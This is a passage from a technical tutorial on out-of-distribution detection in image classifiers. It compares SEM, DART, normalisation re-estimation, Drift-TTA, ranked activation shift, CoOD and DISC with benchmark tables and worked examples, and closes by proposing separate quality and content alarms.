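In real photographs, style and content are often not independent. Suppose that half the training images show dogs, 90% of them by day, and the other half show cats, 90% of them by night. Dogs at night then make up 5% of all images and dogs by day 45%, while night and day images make up 50% each. SEM gives a dog at night a score of log(0.05/0.5) = log 0.1 and a dog by day a score of log(0.45/0.5) = log 0.9. If style and content were independent, both dogs would score log 0.5.

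If content and style are not independent, the subtraction gives log p(x_s | x_n), which measures how common the content is among images of the same style. A familiar animal in an unusual setting can therefore look abnormal.

The subtraction can also overcorrect. If a photograph of tree bark had log-likelihoods of −60 for its final features and −70 for its style, its SEM score would be +10, more normal than any dog in the table. The final features may not retain all the style information in the first layer, so the two terms may not cancel.

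### What SEM achieved

Yang and colleagues tested SEM on three tasks, using small networks that were already old in 2022. For digits, the training images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and the altered known classes were postal digits and house numbers. For objects, the network learned CIFAR-10, and the altered images were CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet photographs of the same classes. In the medical task, a network looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and then received X-rays from two others. The table gives the full-spectrum AUROC:

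| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis | SEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, near-OOD | 36.12% | 69.76% | 88.47% |
| Digits, far-OOD | 54.93% | 67.53% | 69.73% |
| Objects, near-OOD | 71.55% | 72.50% | 75.73% |
| Objects, far-OOD | 72.27% | 74.38% | 78.42% |
| Chest X-rays, near-OOD | 21.70% | 79.96% | 97.24% |
| Chest X-rays, far-OOD | 29.73% | 82.42% | 81.72% |

On digits, MSP usually scored letters and clothing as more normal than the known numerals, more than half of which were house numbers that look very different from MNIST digits. SEM corrected most of these errors. Its advantage on objects was much smaller. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, SEM still accepted 86.77% of near-OOD objects, against 88.83% for MSP (FPR95).

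On near-OOD digit images, the likelihood of the final features alone reached an AUROC of 87.28%, and subtracting the style term added only 1.2 percentage points. The subtraction helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%. Fine-tuning also mattered, since SEM without it reached only 83.03% on the near-OOD images.

On the ordinary MNIST benchmark, where only clean MNIST digits count as ID, the first-layer statistics alone had a near-OOD AUROC of about 99.8%, compared with 96.06% for MSP. A detector can therefore do well on this benchmark by measuring contrast and texture, without recognising digits.

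SEM discards much of that evidence, and it did badly on the same benchmark. The paper gives an average far-OOD FPR95 of 53.03% for SEM and 6.45% for MSP. SEM's true average must be higher, because its FPR95 on the four individual test sets ranged from 54% to 91%. SEM was also weak in the X-ray detector, where its AUROC for telling chest X-rays from CIFAR-10 photographs was 52.50%, barely better than guessing. A developer who uses SEM should keep a separate check for images that look nothing like the training data.

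### Tracking two prototypes as corruption moves them

SEM compares every image with clusters fitted once, on the training data. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead let the reference points move. They assume that images arrive in a stream and that the same corruption affects known and new classes at the same time, as when fog covers a road.

Their starting point was an experiment with the true labels. They averaged the features of all the ID images and of all the OOD images, then drew a line between the two averages. The two groups remained well separated along this line under every corruption, although the line itself moved. The method, DART, estimates the two averages, or prototypes, without labels:

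1. Score the first batch with MSP and split it into likely ID and likely OOD images. Otsu's method chooses the split that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. The mean features of the two groups are the first prototypes, p_I and p_O.
2. Score each image z in the next batch by its relative distance from them:

   R(z) = 1 − ‖z − p_I‖ / (‖z − p_I‖ + ‖z − p_O‖)

3. Split the batch again with Otsu's method, this time using R. Drop images unusually far from their group's prototype, and compute the mean of each remaining group.
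4. Move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its new mean, then continue with the next batch.
5. At every tenth batch, check whether the prototypes have changed places. The check averages the features of images with a high MSP. If the OOD prototype is less than half as far from that average as the ID prototype, and also closer in direction, swap them.

DART does this at several layers and averages the values of R, because noise and blur damage different layers.

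An example with one feature shows how the prototypes track the shift. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 for dogs and 10 for foxes, and fog adds 6 to the feature for both. A typical foggy dog at 6 now scores 0.40, and a typical foggy fox at 16 scores 0.27. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag both. Otsu's method places the threshold between the two scores, so the batch still splits correctly, and the prototypes move to 1.2 and 11.2. The dog's score is then 0.52 and the fox's 0.24. As the prototypes catch up over later batches, the dog's score approaches 1 and the fox's approaches 0.

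Lee and colleagues tested DART with all 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity, applied to the known and the new classes alike. The averages cover five outlier sets for each training set:

| Detector | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 72.8% | 71.6% | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| KNN | 37.8% | 95.6% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 62.0% | 78.9% | 63.3% | 91.0% |
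| ODIN | 80.0% | 59.3% | 64.5% | 85.1% |
| OODD | 73.7% | 67.6% | 83.6% | 54.4% |
| DART | 89.1% | 19.2% | 77.7% | 52.7% |

OODD also learns from the stream, but only about outliers, and it keeps a fixed store of training features. Its AUROC was higher than DART's on CIFAR-100. DART did much better on ImageNet, though not on every outlier set. Four of the five sets consist of scenes, plants or textures. The fifth, ImageNet-O, contains photographs chosen to resemble ImageNet in complexity, and DART's AUROC on it was only 66.6%.

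### What the stream must contain

DART needs a steady supply of images from both known and new classes. In the main tests, each batch held 100 of each. When 90% of a batch was ID, the AUROC in one ImageNet test fell from 96.5% to 70.3%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised it back to 96.2%, and with these changes it was still 89.2% when 99% of the images were ID. But an operator without labels can't easily assemble balanced batches. If the stream contains no new classes, Otsu's method will still split the images into two groups.

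Out-of-distribution images are harder to detect when they arrive one at a time than when they arrive in batches. On scenes from Places, DART had an AUROC of 96.3% with batches, compared with 76.1% when images arrived one at a time after a balanced start of 200 images.

The assumption that ID and OOD images are equally corrupted matters even more. With ImageNet photographs at severity 5 and plant photographs at severity 1, the AUROC was 0.29%, an almost perfect reversal. With the severities exchanged, it was 100%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the badly damaged ID images had a lower MSP than the mildly damaged plant images, so the check for swapped prototypes did not trigger. They think such a difference in severity is unlikely when all the images come from one scene.

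That mismatch, however, is the central difficulty in full-spectrum detection. DART can separate foggy dogs from foggy foxes, but if only some of the pictures are foggy, the strongest division in the batch may be between foggy and clear pictures.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Other methods try to undo the movement of the features. For networks with batch normalisation, the simplest is to replace each channel's stored mean and standard deviation with values computed from the current batch. In the earlier example, noise raised the standard deviation of a filter's output from 0.10 to 0.17. If every image in the batch has this noise, dividing by 0.17 instead of 0.10 brings the channel's average after ReLU back from 0.69 to 0.40.

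The correction gives the wrong averages for both clean and noisy images when a batch mixes them. If half the images are clean and half are noisy, the batch's standard deviation is 0.14, and the averages after ReLU are 0.28 for the clean images and 0.49 for the noisy ones.

Re-estimating the statistics can also hide new classes. Suppose a channel averages 0 on dogs and 2 on foxes, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In a batch containing only foxes, re-estimation moves their average to 0, the dogs' original average. In a batch with equal numbers of dogs and foxes, it shrinks the gap between their averages from 2 to 1.4. A developer should therefore compute the statistics from images known to show familiar classes, such as a short calibration recording made with the same camera.

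Most vision transformers have no stored normalisation statistics to replace. A related method, TENT, adjusts the learned scale and offset of the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) reports that TENT barely changed a vision transformer's accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which was 61.2% with TENT and 61.6% without it.

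### Learning to reverse the drift

Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao's own method, Drift-TTA, learns the correction in advance. It adds small trainable modules to a frozen transformer and trains them on pairs of clean and corrupted images. Training moves the corrupted image's average features after each block towards those of its clean counterpart. A penalty discourages changes to images already clean. If there are no clean images, the developer can pair a corrupted image with a more heavily corrupted copy, so the modules learn at least the direction of the drift.

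In the online version, the modules stay fixed, but the network adjusts the strength of each correction to make its predictions on the current batch more confident. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, this raised the same transformer's average accuracy from 61.6% to 78.2%, or to 74.9% when the modules were trained without clean images. For each corruption type, the modules had trained only on the other 14, so the correction carried over to unfamiliar types. But for impulse noise, the version trained without clean images lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 45.3%.

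Sabour and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration only on known classes, so a developer would still need to check the corrected features on new ones. A module that moves the features of foggy dogs towards those of clear dogs may also move the features of foggy foxes, a new class, towards clear dogs. Adjusting the strength of the correction to increase confidence adds another risk, because a fox should receive low confidence.

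### Keeping only the order of the features

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, correct the penultimate features without training. They sort the features of each ID image from smallest to largest and average the sorted lists. For a new image, they replace the smallest feature with the smallest value in the averaged list, the second smallest with the second, and so on. If the averaged list is (0, 1, 5), the features (9, 2, 4) become (5, 0, 1). The classifier then computes its logits from the new values.

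If fog halved every feature, their order and the result would stay the same. But if it weakened some features more than others, it could change their order and cause a false alarm.

The method had an average AUROC of 86.6% on OpenOOD's standard ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50, compared with 84.0% for the plain energy score and 90.4% for SCALE. On ConvNeXt-B, whose penultimate features can be negative, it reached 84.9%, compared with 59.4% for energy and 65.2% for SCALE. The gains show that the method suits many networks. But these tests use clean images of the known classes, so they don't show whether the method can tell a blurred image of a known class from an image of an unknown class.

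### Looking for the parts of an object

A sketch of a dog still has a head, ears and legs, although its texture is very different from a photograph's. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses such parts in a detector called CoOD. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, and CLIP locates them in the image. One score measures how well the parts match their descriptions. The other compares their arrangement with that in stored in-distribution images, so a cup with its handle inside should look abnormal.

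One test is close to the full-spectrum setting. The ID images were artworks, sketches, difficult photographs and newly collected photographs of 314 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images were ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. CoOD had an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 69.0% for the best competing method and 66.3% for a CLIP version of MSP. However, CoOD's FPR95 was still 58.1%.

CoOD's advantage depended on the kind of change. Its AUROC was 93.6% on photographs of familiar objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds, below ODIN's 95.1%. Noise and blur may be harder for it than sketches, because they can hide the parts. CoOD is also slow, processing about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for the CLIP version of MSP on the same computer.

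### Sorting shifts by type

Each of these detectors reduces an image to a single score, which isn't enough to determine why the image is unusual. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, two different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so they can't be separated by any threshold.

Their method, DISC, keeps many numbers instead. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from ID images. DISC adds noise to a new image at several strengths, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and restored versions. The comparisons include pixel values, local structure, texture and fine detail. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which pattern of differences belongs to which type of shift.

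For CIFAR-10, the types were images altered to fool a classifier, mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blackened, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they were corrupted photographs, two sets of difficult photographs, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table gives the share of images that each method assigned to the right type:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 37.6% | 20.2% |
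| Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| All the ordinary scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining ordinary scores worked almost as well as the diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC was far better. But both tests involved recognising particular datasets. A classifier that can tell images with blackened pixels from images of butterflies may not have learned a general difference between quality and content. It also needs labelled examples of each type.

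### A design with two alarms

Jaziri and colleagues point out that different shifts require different responses, such as cleaning up an image, discarding it or retraining the model. A developer can choose a response to suit the shift without using a diffusion model, by keeping two scores that the earlier methods combine or discard.

The quality alarm uses the style description from SEM, which is the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel (128 numbers for ResNet-18). The developer fits one cluster to the style descriptions of the training images and measures each new input's Mahalanobis distance from it. The content alarm uses whichever score best separates withheld classes from the training classes at a late layer, such as MSP or the distance to the class clusters.

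The content alarm needs a separate threshold for each level of image quality. To set these thresholds, the developer corrupts held-back images of known classes at several severities and groups them by quality score. In the earlier example with 512 features, the threshold of 566 flagged 97% of the blurred dogs. A threshold of about 706 for blurred images would flag only 5% of them. If blur doesn't change how much a fox differs from the known classes, the new threshold would still flag about 62% of the blurred foxes, compared with 76% of the sharp foxes at the old threshold.

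Moving the centroid can work better than raising the threshold. If blur shifts all the dogs in the same way, a centroid fitted to blurred dogs removes the 128 that blur added to their average squared distance. The threshold can then stay at 566, and the detector catches 76% of the blurred foxes too. Real blur will not shift every dog equally, so the gain will be smaller.

Each alarm adds false alarms of its own. Two alarms that each flag 5% of normal images can together flag up to 10%, so a developer who wants no more than 5% in total should allow each alarm 2.5%. The response then depends on which alarms go off:

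| Quality alarm | Content alarm | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Ordinary image | Use the classifier's answer |
| On | Off | Blur, noise, poor light or a new camera | Take another picture if possible; otherwise use the answer only if the classifier was accurate at this quality in tests |
| Off | On | New class | Withhold the answer, ask a person, and save the image for labelling |
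| On | On | New class, severe damage or both | Withhold the answer and take a better picture; if the content alarm persists, treat the image as a new class |

Quality alarms are also worth counting over time. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, 200 normal images should produce about five alarms. If 200 images from one camera produce 40, someone should inspect the camera, even if the classifier's answers still look right. Content alarms are more useful one by one, since a single unfamiliar object on the road may require the car to slow down.

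The developer should test both scores on the four groups of dogs and foxes, using corruptions that weren't used to set the thresholds. The quality score should separate sharp dogs from blurred dogs, with an AUROC near 50% for sharp dogs against sharp foxes. The content score should separate sharp dogs from sharp foxes, with an AUROC near 50% for sharp dogs against blurred dogs. The quality alarm is likely to go off for new classes too when they come from a different source, because first-layer statistics alone separated MNIST digits from letters almost perfectly. A quality alarm is therefore a reason to check the camera, but not proof that the camera is at fault.
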